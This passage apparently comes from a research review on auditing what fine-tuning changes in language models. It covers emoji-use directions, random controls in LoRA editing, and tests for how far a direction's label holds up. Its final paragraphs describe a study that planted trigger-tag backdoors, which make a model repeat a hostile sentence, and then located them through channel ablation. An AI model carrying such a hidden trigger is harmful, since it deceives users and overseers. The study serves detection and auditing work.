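Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find out what fine-tuning had taught three released chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction, and had a language model summarise what each set had in common in at most ten words. Emojis appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen2.5-7B, 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 for OLMo 7B. On 50 new prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked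 first on both measures, but OLMo used emojis far more often than Llama despite having one fewer summary that included them.

For OLMo, Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the summaries with samples of the training data. Politics made up 3.7% of the SFT sample but appeared in no summaries, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only 0.1% and appeared in three. They suggest that a topic may not change the model's behaviour just because it is in the data. That is plausible, but it means that the directions can't be read as a list of what the training data contained.

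Many directions also seemed to mix functions. At one end of a direction in Llama, the ten sampled conversations included Chinese political essays, programming help, Japanese translation and a question about the First World War. The short summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. A reader who saw only the most extreme conversation might have called the direction political.

### Testing what a direction does

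A label for a direction should predict something that the auditor didn't use to choose it. The emoji test did this by using new prompts and comparing several models. In a stricter test, the auditor would also predict which behaviours stay the same when the direction is changed. Otherwise, the auditor could miss side effects, such as the lower safety scores that Ye and colleagues usually found after keeping one amplified RLVR direction. The label would also have more support if its direction agreed with one found in another way, such as the persona direction that Drake and Eberstadt derived from activations.

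Random controls are important because even arbitrary edits can improve a score. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, changed the strengths of the components in trained LoRA adapters without changing their directions. To decide which to strengthen, they estimated how a small change in each strength would affect the loss on 128 examples:

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update. Two components of equal size can have very different values of gₖ, so size is a poor measure of a component's effect on a task.

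On a commonsense test, changing the strengths according to the sign and size of gₖ raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 74.0% to 78.4%, while random changes gave 74.3%. This suggests that the estimates contained information about the components. But the same method reduced Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test from 59.0% to 17.3%, while random changes gave 59.7%. Across eight combinations of model and task, random changes beat the unedited adapter in five, by at most 0.7 points. A small improvement after editing a direction is therefore weak evidence about what that direction does.

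The random directions should include some from within the update's leading subspace. In the example with two behaviours 60 degrees apart, p and q span the same plane as a and b. Random directions chosen from the whole space would probably do worse than p, but that would only show that the plane matters. Rotating p and q within the plane would test whether the SVD had found the right directions there.

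Masiak and colleagues trained models to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger tag, then used demanding causal tests to find the adapter channels responsible. Removing the chosen channels had to stop the behaviour on every prompt in a separate test set. Keeping only those channels had to reproduce the behaviour as reliably as the full adapter does, within statistical error. For comparison, they also removed random sets of channels of the same size. Adapter channels aren't singular directions, but the same tests would work for both.

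Ordinary LoRA usually failed this last comparison. In five of the six groups of models, removing a random set typically stopped the backdoor too. The chosen sets in these groups covered more than half of the adapter, so removing a random set that large would probably disrupt almost anything the adapter had learned.

Masiak and colleagues had more success with TopKLoRA, an adapter that uses only the few most active channels for each token. The sets of channels they removed were smaller, and in five of the six groups, removing a random set typically left the backdoor working on at least 92% of prompts. When they adapted nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, removing the chosen set preserved about 98% of the improvement in instruction-following, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA. Individual behaviours may therefore be easier to isolate when the adapter is trained to separate them than when auditors look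 for separation afterwards.

They also tested the search method on backdoors whose location they knew, because they had let the backdoor examples change only certain channels during training. When they allowed changes to 8 of the 64 channels in each adapted matrix, typically 98% of the channels the search found were among the allowed ones, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When they allowed only two channels per matrix, the figure was 39%, compared with 3% expected by chance.

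Even here, the behaviour had no unique location, since several different sets of channels could produce it. Keeping all the designated channels reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of 11 models, but keeping a smaller set of them worked in all 11, apparently because some channels suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was gone. The tests also require knowing the trigger, so they can confirm a suspected backdoor but can't find an unknown one.
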